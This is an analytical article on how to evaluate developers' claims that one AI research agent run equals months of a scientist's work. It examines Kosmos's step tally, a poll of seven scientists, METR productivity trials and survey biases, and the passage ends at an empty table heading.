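# Judging claims that an AI research run equals months of PhD-level work

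## What the claim says and what it could mean

A research agent is one or more language models running in a loop with tools, such as literature search and code execution, to pursue a research objective. Since late 2025, several developers have described their agents' output in terms of human working time. The best-documented claim of this kind concerns Kosmos, an agent that the company Edison Scientific released on 5 November 2025. In the release announcement, *Kosmos*, Rodriques and Hinks (2025) wrote that a single run can accomplish work equal to six months of a PhD or postdoctoral scientist's time. A run is one execution of the agent on one objective, from the prompt to the final report, and for Kosmos it lasts up to 12 hours.

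Edison is a commercial spinout of FutureHouse, which had built earlier research agents, and at launch it charged $200 a run. Rodriques and Hinks wrote that the six-month number shocked them and that they were very sceptical at first. They gave three reasons for believing it anyway: a poll of seven scientists who had tried the system (an average of 6.14 months), a count of the agent's steps converted into hours (4.1 months), and three findings that people had already made, each with about four months of work. These estimates are similar but don't measure the same quantity, which causes much of the difficulty in judging such claims.

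### How a Kosmos run works

A scientist starts a Kosmos run by supplying a research objective and a dataset. According to *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper behind the announcement, the software then works in cycles, each with up to ten tasks running in parallel. Some tasks go to a data analysis agent, which writes and executes code in a Jupyter notebook (a document that holds code together with its output). Others go to a literature agent, which searches for and reads papers. When the tasks finish, the software adds summaries of the results to a shared store, the "structured world model", then queries it to propose the next cycle's tasks. Once the software classes the objective as complete, it writes three or four reports in which every statement cites either a paper or a notebook.

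Edison presents the shared store as the new part of Kosmos. A language model can take in only a limited length of text at once, so earlier agents lost track of their work after a certain number of steps. Because Kosmos keeps summaries outside any single agent's working text, an analysis in cycle 15 can build on a paper from cycle 2. Edison calls this store a "world model", which may mislead readers who know the term from elsewhere in AI, where it means a model that predicts the effects of an agent's actions. Edison's engineers use the term in that sense too, but in the paper's account of a run, the world model mostly keeps a record of the work, like a laboratory notebook.

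In one published run, for example, Kosmos was given measurements of small molecules in the brains of mice, some of them cooled, and asked to find which metabolic changes might explain why cooling protects the brain from injury. Kosmos checked that the groups were comparable, rescaled the data, and looked for the molecules that differed most. It identified nucleotide metabolism (the chemistry of the building blocks of DNA and RNA) as the most affected pathway. The literature agent then searched for earlier work on how cells recycle nucleotides under cold and lack of oxygen, and Kosmos ran further analyses to test whether the cells might be making new nucleotides instead. Mitchener and colleagues point out that the data could not settle this because the measurements covered levels at one moment, not rates.

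An average Kosmos run executes 42,000 lines of code across 166 data analysis tasks and reads 1,500 papers across 36 literature tasks, or roughly 250 lines per analysis and 40 papers per literature task. These figures measure activity, and an analysis uses as much code whether or not it produces a useful result. Rodriques and Hinks say that Kosmos often follows unproductive leads or pursues results that are statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant, so they often run it several times on the same objective. But the headline figure is for a single run, and a user who needs three runs to get one good report has to read all three reports.

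All of this work also happens at a computer. Other people collect the data before the run begins and have to do any experiments the report suggests. So "six months of a scientist's work" can only mean six months of reading, analysis and writing, which for many biologists is the smaller part of a project.

### Later claims of the same form

The six-month figure describes the November 2025 design of Kosmos, which Edison has since replaced. *How We Built Kosmos* (White, Skarlinski and colleagues, May 2026) calls that design "Legacy Kosmos" and presents a rebuilt version that discusses its approach with the user and takes feedback as it works. *Building AI-Native Biopharma* (Rodriques, 2026) announces the new version and a partnership with the drug company Incyte, but gives no figure in months for the new version. A single run is also a less natural unit for an agent that a researcher steers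 along the way.

Other groups have made similar claims with weaker evidence. *OpenScientist*, by Roberts, Abrams and colleagues (2026), reports that their open-source agent, running on Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, took minutes to complete biomedical analyses that domain scientists estimated would take people weeks to months. Four of the paper's authors, including Roberts, also wrote the Kosmos paper, so the two claims do not come from wholly separate groups. For one of the four main case studies, on gene activity in neurons damaged by Alzheimer's disease, the paper compares the output to only several days of expert work. In another, the team ran the agent ten times while correcting its instructions and data, because it had made errors such as reading empty spreadsheet cells as zeros, which meant it counted people with no brain scan as having a negative one. The work appeared in *Nature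 Medicine* on 16 November 2026. Frontier's *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery* (2026), an entry on a website that scores new papers, notes that the comparison of minutes with months is the authors' own estimate.

A claim about Biomni, a biomedical agent from Stanford, relies on a statement by Leskovec, one of its developers. According to Stanford University (2026), developing a hypothesis can take a scientist weeks or even months, and Leskovec said that Biomni can do this work in minutes. In a more specific but smaller example, Biomni spent about 40 minutes sorting and analysing 450 files of blood-sugar, food and exercise data, and Refractor's *First 'co-scientist' agent set to rapidly accelerate biomedical discoveries* cites Leskovec's estimate that a person would have needed 60 hours or more, which is at least a week and a half of full-time work.

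The Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz made a slightly different claim, about a supervised project rather than a single run. *Vibe physics* describes how Schwartz guided Claude Opus 4.5 through a particle physics calculation at the end of December 2025, and reports a finished paper "in two weeks instead of the usual year". The comparison again rests on estimates, but Schwartz spells them out: one to two years working with a second-year graduate student, and three to five months working alone. Schwartz had first asked all the leading models for the whole paper in a one-paragraph request, and all of them failed.

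### Human-equivalent time and the working month

All these developers are estimating human-equivalent time, which is the working time that a stated kind of person would need for the work credited to a run. It is separate from the time the run took. When OpenAI, PerturbAI and Scripps Research used 1,946 agents to turn existing mouse-brain results into leads for laboratory tests, news coverage such as EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026) highlighted the run time of 32 minutes. The human-equivalent time can't be worked out from that figure.

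Schwartz's estimates for the same paper differ by a factor of about two to eight depending on whether a student takes part, so the choice of person matters a great deal. The estimates also explain an apparent mismatch in the essay, which describes both a year reduced to two weeks and a tenfold acceleration. Reducing a year to two weeks is a 26-fold acceleration, while tenfold fits only the upper end of the estimate for the professor alone.

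"The work credited to a run" is also unclear when some of the output is wrong. Scientists who checked a sample of statements from Kosmos reports found 79.4% of them accurate, and it is not obvious how many months to credit for the rest. A person who got a fifth of a six-month project wrong would still have worked for six months, but nobody would pay for more work to get the same errors.

The word "month" can also mean different things. A working month is the number of hours counted as a month of labour. Mitchener and colleagues use 174, which is about 40 hours a week with no holidays. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete, uses 167, or about 2,000 hours a year. The 4% difference is small enough to ignore. But a researcher who says "that would have taken me six months" may mean calendar months, which can contain far fewer hours of work on the project, because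 scientists also teach, sit on committees and keep several projects going. For someone who gives half of a full-time week to a project, six calendar months contain three working months.

### Four meanings of "six months"

A figure in months could refer to at least four things: the time a person would need to repeat the agent's steps, the time a person would need to reach the same findings by their own route, the calendar time a real project took, or the time somebody actually saved. A small invented project shows how much these times can differ.

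Suppose a hospital laboratory has protein measurements from 300 kidney patients and wants to know which proteins predict a rapid decline. It gives a research agent the data overnight. By morning the agent has read 600 papers, run 99 analyses and written a report with one useful finding, that the level of a particular protein rises well before the kidneys fail.

The claim could refer to the time a person would need to repeat the run's steps. At 15 minutes per paper and two hours per analysis, the reading would take 150 hours and the analysis 198, for a total of 348 hours, or two working months.

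The claim could refer to the time a person would need to reach the same finding. A postdoctoral researcher who knows the field would read 40 papers (10 hours) rather than 600, try a dozen analyses (24 hours), and spend another 53 hours thinking, discussing and writing. The total is 87 hours, or half a working month.

"Months" could mean calendar time. A doctoral student at another hospital has already answered the same question. His project took six months, from January to the end of June. He worked on it one day a week, about 208 hours in all, and spent the other days teaching and working on his thesis.

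*Time saved.* Before the run, the postdoctoral researcher spent 10 hours cleaning the data and wording the objective. Afterwards, she spent 30 hours checking the report and 12 hours redoing an analysis that had treated blank cells as zeros. The run replaced 87 hours of her work but required 52, so it saved her a net 35 hours.

| Meaning | Hours of human work | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the agent's steps | 348 | 2 |
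| Reaching the same finding | 87 | 0.5 |
| Calendar time of a real project | 208, spread over half a year | 6 |
| Net time saved | 35 | 0.2 |

The agent's developer could advertise "six months of research overnight" on its website and cite a real project as evidence, even though the researcher would notice that she had gained about four days.

The order of these numbers can vary. In the Kosmos case, the estimate for reaching the same findings was higher than the estimate for repeating the steps, the reverse of the kidney project. That can easily happen when choosing the steps is the slow part and they look simple once chosen. Net time saved can be negative when a report is long and hard to check. It also assumes that somebody would otherwise have done the work. If the laboratory had never planned to look at its kidney data, the run saved no time. It took 52 hours and produced a finding, which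 may still have been an excellent use of those hours.

Schwartz's project provides real numbers for a rough version of the same exercise. Pattison (2026), in *The ‘atomic bomb’ of AI-driven science*, reports that Schwartz spent more than 50 hours overseeing the model. If the three to five months of working alone were full-time, they come to 520 to 870 hours, and the saving in the professor's labour is tenfold or better. If the professor could give only a quarter of each working week to the calculation, they come to 130 to 220 hours, and the saving is about fourfold at most. Either would be a remarkable result for two weeks in December, but the published estimates don't settle which one is right.

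Edison's documents use more than one of these meanings. The poll asked users how long they would have needed to come to the same conclusion, which is about reaching the same findings. Rodriques and Hinks discuss the answers as "time saved", and Mitchener and colleagues call the step count "estimated time savings". Neither number is a saving in the ordinary sense, because neither is net of the hours a scientist spends preparing a run and checking its output. The comparison with earlier human projects is closest to calendar time. Rodriques and Hinks acknowledge this problem by asking what fraction of those months the scientists actually spent on the work.

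### Five ways to put a number on it

There are five main ways of arriving at a human-equivalent time, or at something that can stand in for one:

- A step tally counts the agent's actions and multiplies each by an assumed human duration.
- An expert estimate is a researcher's answer to the question of how long they would have needed to reach the same findings.
- A rediscovery test gives an agent a question that people have already answered, withholds the answer, and compares the results.
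- A human baseline is a time or score measured from people who did the task themselves, and from many such times METR calculates a model's 50% time horizon, the human task length at which it expects the model to succeed half the time.
- A direct comparison gives agents and researchers the same open problem and sees who gets further.

None of them yields the net time saved unless somebody also logs the hours that people spend on preparation, checking and repair.

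## Counting an agent's steps and converting them to human hours

A step tally is the easiest of the five methods to reproduce, because it needs only a log of the agent's actions and some assumptions about how fast people work. The procedure has five steps:

1. List the kinds of action that will count, such as reading a paper or running an analysis.
2. Count how often the agent took each one.
3. Decide how long a person would need for one action of each kind.
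4. Multiply each count by its duration and add up the hours.
5. Divide by the hours in a working month.

For Kosmos, Mitchener and colleagues counted papers and data analyses. They assumed that an expert takes 15 minutes to read a full paper and two hours to do one analysis in a notebook. An average run covers 1,500 papers (375 hours) and 166 analyses (332 hours). The total is 707 hours, or 4.1 months at 174 hours a month.

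The counts come from records of the runs, and there is little reason to doubt them. The durations are assumptions, and the answer moves a long way when they change:

| Papers read | Minutes per paper | Hours per analysis | Total hours | Working months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 15 | 2 | 707 | 4.1 (published) |
| 150 | 15 | 2 | 370 | 2.1 |
| 150 | 15 | 1 | 204 | 1.2 |
| 1,500 | 15 | 4 | 1,039 | 6.0 |
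| 1,500 | 32 | 2 | 1,132 | 6.5 |

Mitchener and colleagues give a standard deviation of 0.85 months, which describes how much the totals varied from run to run and is not a margin of error. If an analysis really takes four hours, the estimates for all the runs are too low, and the standard deviation doesn't show it. The paper also gives the number of runs as six in the text and seven in the figure caption. This matters much less than the choice of durations, because a missing run would have to differ from the average by 3.5 months to move it by half a month.

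The tally counts papers and notebooks, so it also leaves out the time people need to choose the next analysis, discuss results with colleagues and write reports. The published figure is therefore probably too high in some places and too low in others, and the errors may not cancel.

### Reading 1,500 papers

Reading makes up 53% of the 707 hours, and few scientists would read that much. Tenopir, King and colleagues (2015), in *Scholarly article seeking, reading, and use*, surveyed faculty at five US universities in 2012 and found that they read about 21 articles a month, spending 32 minutes on each. At that rate, 1,500 papers would take six years. The Kosmos tally assumes someone reading full-time who gets through almost 700 papers a month. Tenopir and colleagues removed extreme answers from their data and gave 500 articles in a month as an example of an unreasonable one. The survey is old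 and only about 8% of the faculty responded, but the true reading rate would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion.

A scientist who spends months on one question may well read more than the average professor. The table's figure of 150 papers allows for this, since it is more than the surveyed faculty read in six months for all purposes.

The 15 minutes per paper is doubtful for a different reason, because the software doesn't read a paper the way a person does. Mitchener and colleagues cite PaperQA2 for their literature agent. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes how PaperQA2 finds candidate papers with a keyword search, splits them into passages and ranks the passages by how closely they match the question. A language model then summarises and scores the top 30 or so, and the best 5 to 15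 summaries go into the answer. If Kosmos works similarly, a paper could be counted because of a single passage. A person might find the relevant paragraph in two minutes by searching the paper, which would reduce the reading from 375 hours to 50 and the whole tally to 2.2 months.

A broad search can still be valuable, for example if it turns up a result from a field that the scientist doesn't follow, but its value has little to do with the hours a person would have needed. In a May note on productivity, METR (2026) explains that when AI makes a task faster, people do much more of it, so counting the extra work at its old duration overstates the benefit. In one of METR's examples, an engineer divides the day between documents, which take an hour each, and code changes, which take five hours. AI then cuts a code change to one hour, so the engineer makes many more of them. Without AI, the new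 day's output would have taken three times as long to produce, but under METR's assumptions it is worth only about 2.2 times as much. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that people do only because AI has made it faster. Reading most of the 1,500 papers probably fits that description.

### Activity counted as output

Suppose two agents receive the same data and reach the same finding. One runs 40 analyses. The other runs 120, because it repeats some of them and spends others on a lead that yields nothing. Counting each analysis as two human hours credits the efficient agent with 80 hours of research and the wasteful one with 240.

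Rodriques and Hinks wrote that Kosmos becomes more likely to go down "rabbit holes" the longer a run lasts, and they suspect that with enough cycles the value of a run would start to fall. The tally of papers and notebooks would still rise, because every cycle adds to it.

In one published run, the team gave Kosmos protein measurements from the neurons of people with Alzheimer's disease and let it run for 35 cycles, generating reports after cycle 8 and cycle 35. They judged that the discoveries from cycle 8 made a more cohesive story than those from cycle 35. If every cycle involved a similar amount of work, the tally after cycle 35 would be more than four times as high as after cycle 8. The later cycles may still have helped, since the final report drew on analyses from all 35, but they are unlikely to have made the result four times as good.

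Most of a run's tasks also never appear in its report. According to Mitchener and colleagues, an average report has three or four discovery narratives, each based on eight or nine tasks. If no task supports two narratives, that makes 24 to 36 tasks out of about 202. The same share of the 707 hours would be 84 to 126 hours, or 0.5 to 0.7 months. This estimate is too strict, because scientists also try things that fail, and someone starting from scratch wouldn't know which 30 analyses to run. A fair figure is between 0.5 and 4.1 months, and counting tasks can't narrow that range.

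Edison's later research also suggests that more activity doesn't mean better work. In *BixBench3*, Koch, Wassie and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the raw data from 20 published biology studies, told them which methods to use, and measured how much of the original output each model reproduced. Models that scored at least 0.40 out of 1 averaged between 28 and 179 million tokens (the small units of text that a model processes) per task, while lower-scoring models averaged between 8 and 285 million. Agents got stuck in repetitive retry loops about 2.2 times as often in the lowest-scoring group of attempts as overall, and never in the 65 attempts in the highest-scoring group.

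A tally of tokens or individual actions would count those loops as work. Edison counts whole notebooks, so a loop inside one notebook adds nothing, but a redundant notebook still adds two hours.

### Where the two hours come from

Rodriques and Hinks describe the two-hour figure as "aligned with METR's estimates" of how long a software task current agents can handle. Those estimates are 50% time horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed half the time. A time horizon is a limit on difficulty, so it can't be used as the average length of an analysis. If the typical Kosmos analysis were at the limit, about half of the analyses would fail, and it would be odd to credit all 166.

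Using a time horizon also makes the human hours assigned to a notebook depend on which AI model wrote it. The METR paper that Mitchener and colleagues cite for their assumption, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), gives about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, while Rodriques and Hinks put METR's figure for the same model at roughly four hours. For the same papers and notebooks, these three durations produce totals of 3.0, 4.3 and 6.0 months. Koch and colleagues note that the time horizon had passed 16 hours by 2026. At 16 hours per notebook, the same run would count as 17 months, although a scientist would need no longer than before to repeat it.

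Two hours could still be about right. Evidence for it would have to come from data analysis, because METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR (2026) warned in January that time horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude. Koch and colleagues mention one relevant benchmark, GeneBench-Pro, whose creators estimate that each of its genomics problems would take an expert 10 to 40 hours. Each problem requires 3 to 13 statistical decisions that build on one another. If the shortest problems have the fewest decisions, that comes to about three hours per decision. Two hours would then be a little low for a notebook with one such decision and far too low for one with several, though the GeneBench-Pro figures are also estimates.

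Even if two hours per analysis is the right figure, 166 analyses would not amount to a two-month task in METR's sense. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could divide them up. Kosmos's work falls somewhere between one long task and many separate ones, because ten people could divide up the tasks within a cycle, but each new cycle depends on the results of earlier ones.

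### Other conversions from agent activity to human hours

Several groups have converted coding agents' work into human hours by estimating how long a person would need to produce the finished product, which avoids some of these problems. In February 2026, METR (2026) published an analysis of 5,305 transcripts from seven staff members who used the coding agent Claude Code. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful output. Failed requests, abandoned work and time spent setting up the agent all counted as zero. In a comparison of 34 tasks, the model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of estimates by METR's staff, and usually higher.

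Cognition's *Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer* (2026) applies a similar method to Devin, the coding agent that Cognition sells. The company filters out unproductive sessions and estimates the route a human engineer would take, ignoring the agent's detours. In a test on 233 sessions, about half of the estimates were within a factor of two of what users said. Before correction, the estimates from Cognition's model were too low by about half, whereas those from METR's were too high. Anyone who uses a language model to estimate human hours therefore needs to check its estimates against people's in each new setting.

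The research group Epoch AI used three models to estimate how long a person would have needed to make 7,524 code changes that OpenAI had accepted into its public Codex repository. For the median change, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI instructed the models not to add up hours for individual steps, because that would count shared work more than once. Edison's tally does add them up, so if ten notebooks each begin by loading and cleaning the same dataset, it counts that work ten times, though a person would do it once. Epoch AI also treats its results as an upper limit on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less.

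Simple counts of output do worse than these methods. Cognition found that the number of changed lines explained only 27% of the variation in users' time estimates, compared with 54% for its full method. *Transect*, a 2026 paper on software for analysing agents' logs, cautions that token counts alone don't measure scientific effort or research quality.

The product-based approach would be harder to apply to Kosmos. Merging a code change is at least some evidence that the team wanted it. Research reports have no equivalent step, so somebody would first have to decide which findings deserve any credit.

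### What a step tally is good for

The main advantage of a tally is that readers can recalculate it without Edison's help. Anyone who thinks 15 minutes is wrong can substitute another number and get a new total, as in the table above. They can't do that with a scientist's estimate of "about six months". The counts are also useful for comparing runs of the same agent, although a higher count doesn't necessarily mean a better run.

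The tally is weak support for the six-month claim. It is based on different data from the poll of scientists, but reasonable assumptions give anything from about one month to more than six, so it would have seemed consistent with a wide range of poll results.

A developer could make such a tally much more convincing with little extra work. It could publish separate totals for reading, for analyses the report cites, and for analyses it doesn't cite. It could also ask scientists to redo a random sample of the notebooks and record how long they took. If two hours is the right average, 20 notebooks would take one person about a week.

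## Asking researchers how long the work would have taken them

The six-month figure comes from a poll of scientists. Kosmos had no user interface during testing, so the scientists sent Edison a research objective, and Edison ran the agent and returned the reports. The scientists then estimated how long the same work would have taken them. For runs of 20 cycles, seven scientists gave an average estimate of 6.14 months, with a standard deviation of 2.49 months.

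Mitchener and colleagues call the seven collaborators, and credit ten of the paper's authors with evaluating the output of Kosmos. One of the ten, Hinks, works for Edison, and four others had supplied data for the published case studies. The seven probably came from this group, so they would have known the data better than almost anyone, but would also have had a reason to want the paper to do well.

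### What Edison asked and what it hid

In the questionnaire, each scientist first described a claim of similar style and scope from their own past work, and gave the calendar time it had taken once the data were in. They then read the Kosmos report and counted the findings that seemed valuable or significant. Finally, they imagined that their lab had received the data on 1 January. They estimated how much calendar time the lab would typically need to generate findings like those in the report without AI tools, and how many full-time employees would be working on the project during that period.

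Months of labour are the project's length in months multiplied by the number of full-time staff, so two people working full-time for three months is six months of labour. Mitchener and colleagues don't explain how they combined the two answers, so the 6.14 could be calendar months or months of labour. The staffing question also gave 1, 1.25 and 1.7 as example answers, all at least one full-time person. The right answer for a side project that a doctoral student works on one day a week would be 0.2, so a respondent who chose 1, the lowest example, would have overstated the labour fivefold.

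The order of the questions probably affected the estimates too. Recalling a real project first is a good idea because it gives respondents something to compare with. Counting the valuable findings just before estimating the time is more doubtful, because it draws attention to the best parts of the report, and there is no question about its errors.

Edison also polled the scientists about reports from cycles 5 and 10, and Rodriques and Hinks describe this as a blinded evaluation, presumably meaning that the scientists didn't know how many cycles had gone into each report. The scientists did know that Kosmos had done the work, because the questionnaire names it, and they had chosen the objectives themselves. They could also click through to the individual analyses, which may have given them some idea of a run's depth. Edison didn't include any reports written by people, so we can't tell whether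 the scientists would have overestimated the time behind those too.

### What seven answers can support

The 95% confidence interval for the mean is 6.14 ± 2.45 × 2.49/√7, or about 3.8 to 8.4 months, where 2.45 is the multiplier for a sample of seven. Mitchener and colleagues call the poll result "much higher" than their step tally of 4.1 months, but the tally is inside the interval, so the poll is too small to show that the two really differ.

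The interval covers only chance variation in which scientists answered, calculated as if Edison had drawn them at random from everyone who might use Kosmos. It doesn't account for errors the respondents shared, so it would still run from 3.8 to 8.4 months if all seven had named twice the true figure. It also doesn't account for the unclear wording, or for scientists with disappointing runs, who may have been less likely to take part.

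Someone deciding whether to pay for a run also cares about a single project rather than the average. Under the same assumptions, an eighth scientist's estimate could fall anywhere from zero to about 12.7 months. Part of that spread must come from real differences in how much work the seven projects needed.

### The scaling result

Rodriques and Hinks report that the estimated time rises linearly with the depth of a run, and call this "one of the first inference-time scaling laws for scientific research". Such a law is a regular relationship between how much computation a trained model uses and how good its results are.

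The estimates may rise linearly with the number of cycles, but they don't rise in proportion to it. Mitchener and colleagues describe them as "roughly doubling" between cycle 5 and cycle 20, while the number of cycles rose fourfold. If the estimates exactly doubled, the figure at cycle 5 was 3.07 months, and the next 15 cycles added another 3.07 months, or about 0.2 months each. A straight line through those two points would give about two months at cycle zero, before the run had done any work.

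The line's starting point depends on what "roughly" means. It is 2.5 months if the estimates rose by a factor of 1.8, 1.2 months if they rose by a factor of 2.5, and zero only if they rose fourfold.

A curve that grows with the square root of the number of cycles also doubles between 5 and 20, and it starts at zero:

| Cycles | Straight line (months) | Square-root curve (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
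| 5 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| 40 | 10.2 | 8.7 |

Within the range Edison tested, the two differ by at most about a quarter of a month, while the standard error of the mean at cycle 20 is 0.9 months. If the same scientists rated all three depths, comparisons between depths are somewhat more precise than that. Even so, seven people and three depths can't establish the curve's shape, which matters a great deal to anyone hoping that longer runs will do years of work.

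The two months may be setup time that the respondents included in every estimate. A lab with an unfamiliar dataset has to clean it, read the background and work out what to ask before it can find anything. A less flattering possibility is that scientists assume any fluent report with plots and citations took a few months of work. Edison could have tested this by including a report from a single cycle.

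The scientists also counted more valuable findings in the deeper runs, which is some evidence that the extra cycles were useful. But Rodriques and Hinks themselves recommend "a further grain of salt" here, because longer runs are also more likely to follow unproductive tangents.

### How far off people's estimates can be

The best evidence comes from software development. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR (2025) compared how much developers believed AI changed their speed with the measured effect. The 16 developers had contributed to their open-source projects for an average of five years. Each listed real tasks from their project and predicted how long every task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for each task.

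The developers completed 246 tasks averaging two hours each and earned $150 an hour. They logged their own time and usually recorded their screens. When they were allowed to use AI, most worked in the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available between February and June 2025.

Before starting, the developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed AI had reduced it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks assigned to AI happened to be slightly harder, and the 19% figure corrects for this.

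The trial is still the best evidence on whether people can tell how much time AI saves them, but it is outdated as a measure of what AI can do. The models are long out of date, and the setting favoured the humans, who knew their large, mature codebases extremely well.

If a task takes 100 minutes without AI, the average developer in the trial would spend 119 minutes on it with AI and then believe that AI had saved a fifth of the time. This implies that the task would have taken 149 minutes without AI, an overestimate of about half. Edison also asked its users how long the work would have taken without AI. Dividing 6.14 months by the same factor gives 4.1 months.

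That correction is only a rough guide, because the developers worked alongside the AI on short tasks, while the Kosmos users read a finished report about a long one. The Kosmos users' error might even be in the opposite direction. People often underestimate how long their own projects will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. A scientist who imagines reaching the findings without any wrong turns could easily name too few months.

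The developers still had a fair idea of which tasks would be long. The correlation between their predicted and actual times was 0.59 for tasks without AI and 0.64 for tasks with it. METR's February analysis of coding transcripts cites a similar result from Anthropic, a correlation of 0.67 on a logarithmic scale for people's estimates of software tickets. However, the developers misjudged the effect of AI. These results suggest that scientists could be better at judging which of two Kosmos runs replaced more work than at estimating how many months of work either one replaced.

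Experts who weren't involved in the project predicted the result less accurately than the developers did. Becker and colleagues gave 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts detailed information about the trial and offered them money for accurate predictions. The economists predicted that AI would reduce the developers' time by 39%, and the machine learning experts predicted 38%.

### The 2026 follow-up and its missing tasks

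In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools. In February, METR (2026) reported data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

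METR considers these numbers unreliable, and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they didn't submit some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another problem was that one developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Paying $50 an hour instead of $150 probably made the problem worse. Time logs were also less reliable, because developers who ran several agents at once often worked on something else while they waited.

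*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside reanalysis from early 2026, estimates how much speed-up the missing people and tasks could conceal. It deliberately fills the gaps with assumptions that favour large effects and arrives at a speed-up of about 20%. Other assumptions would give different results, and the reanalysis explicitly does not present this figure as a best guess. But the correction would have to be much larger to match the reports of developers who say AI makes them several times faster.

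Selection probably skews the Kosmos poll in the opposite direction. METR lost the developers who expected the most from AI, whereas everyone Edison asked had chosen to test an AI scientist.

### Self-reports since then

As of May 2026, METR knew of only one study, the 2025 trial, that had compared the same people's self-reported and measured speed-up. The surveys published in 2026 allow only weaker checks.

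METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, 200 of whom were researchers, academics or PhD students. The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI. When METR asked about the value of their work instead, the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Respondents even gave different answers to two value questions that should have had almost the same answer. Edison asked how long it would take to generate similar findings, which is closer to METR's question about speed. METR expects answers about speed to overstate the benefit because of Cadillac tasks.

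METR looked closely at seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. Two of them had public work that METR could inspect, and METR was confident that both had overstated the gain. The sample also isn't representative, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR tentatively attributes this to their knowing about the 2025 trial and adjusting their answers, but says they may adjust too much. In the February transcript analysis, the language model's estimates implied that the seven staff members were saving time by a factor of 1.5 to 13. When METR asked several of them directly, each gave a lower estimate than the model's. So people don't always give the higher estimate, at least when they have reason to distrust their own impressions.

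Surveys inside AI companies have had more basic problems. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the staff survey it cited provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size, coarse answer options and framing, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". In a small survey, one such mistake can shift the result. If one of the seven Kosmos respondents had written 12 months instead of 6, the average would have risen by almost a month.

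Later in the year, METR examined the pace of AI research at Anthropic with much more access to internal information. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, but wasn't certain why. This measures how quickly a company's models improve, so we can't use it to confirm or refute a researcher's estimate of the hours saved. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations anyway.

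### Why ask people at all

Polls are still useful despite these problems, because experts know about work that leaves no trace in an agent's log. A biologist who has analysed ten similar datasets remembers the week lost to a mislabelled batch and the month spent on an idea that didn't work. Respondents to the Kosmos questionnaire were explicitly told to include the time spent coming up with ideas, which the step tally leaves out.

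Timing researchers instead of asking them for estimates is also expensive. Six working months are 1,044 hours, so timing one person on a six-month project would cost about $157,000 at the $150 an hour that METR paid its developers. The result would measure only that person, who might be unusually fast or slow. METR expects experiments to become even more expensive as AI improves, because the people working without it will take longer by comparison.

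Some projects may have no past project to compare with, because nobody else has had the same mice, measurements and question. METR prefers to time people, but the longest tasks in its test suite are more likely to have estimated human times than measured ones (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Claims about months of work usually have to rest on estimates too, so it matters how good the estimate is.

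### A better poll

A developer that wanted a more trustworthy figure could change the procedure as follows:

1. Before the run, the scientist who supplies the objective estimates how many hours the lab would need to answer it.
2. After the run, the scientist estimates again, and several outside researchers from the same field do so too.
3. The raters receive the agent's report together with at least one human report on a similar dataset, in the same format, without knowing which is which. They also receive a report from a very short run.
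4. Everyone answers in hours of labour, with a low, a middle and a high figure.
5. The raters also estimate finished projects whose hours somebody logged at the time, and the developer uses the results to correct their other estimates.

The early estimate can't cover the exact findings, because nobody knows them yet, but it shows how much reading the report changes the scientist's answer. A scientist who says 300 hours beforehand and 1,000 afterwards may have learned that the question was harder than it looked, or may have been impressed by the report's length.

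Outside raters have no stake in the result, but they can have mistaken beliefs about AI, as the economists and machine learning experts in METR's trial did. The reports should therefore be unlabelled, so that raters don't know whether AI was involved and can only estimate the human work. The short run tests whether the two months at cycle 0 come from the report's appearance. If raters also credit a single cycle with two months, the developer should be wary of the figure for 20 cycles.

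The ranges should be wide because people's measured times differ a lot even on the same task. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change METR's time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A rater who gives a range of five to seven months for a project nobody has attempted is almost certainly overconfident.

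More raters would help with chance but not with bias. If estimates vary as much as they did in the Kosmos poll, it would take about 27 raters to bring the 95% interval down to one month on either side. Calibration deals with the bias, and it needs only a few finished projects. Suppose the raters' middle estimates for four invented projects look like this:

| Project | Logged hours | Estimated hours | Ratio |
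|---|---|---|---|
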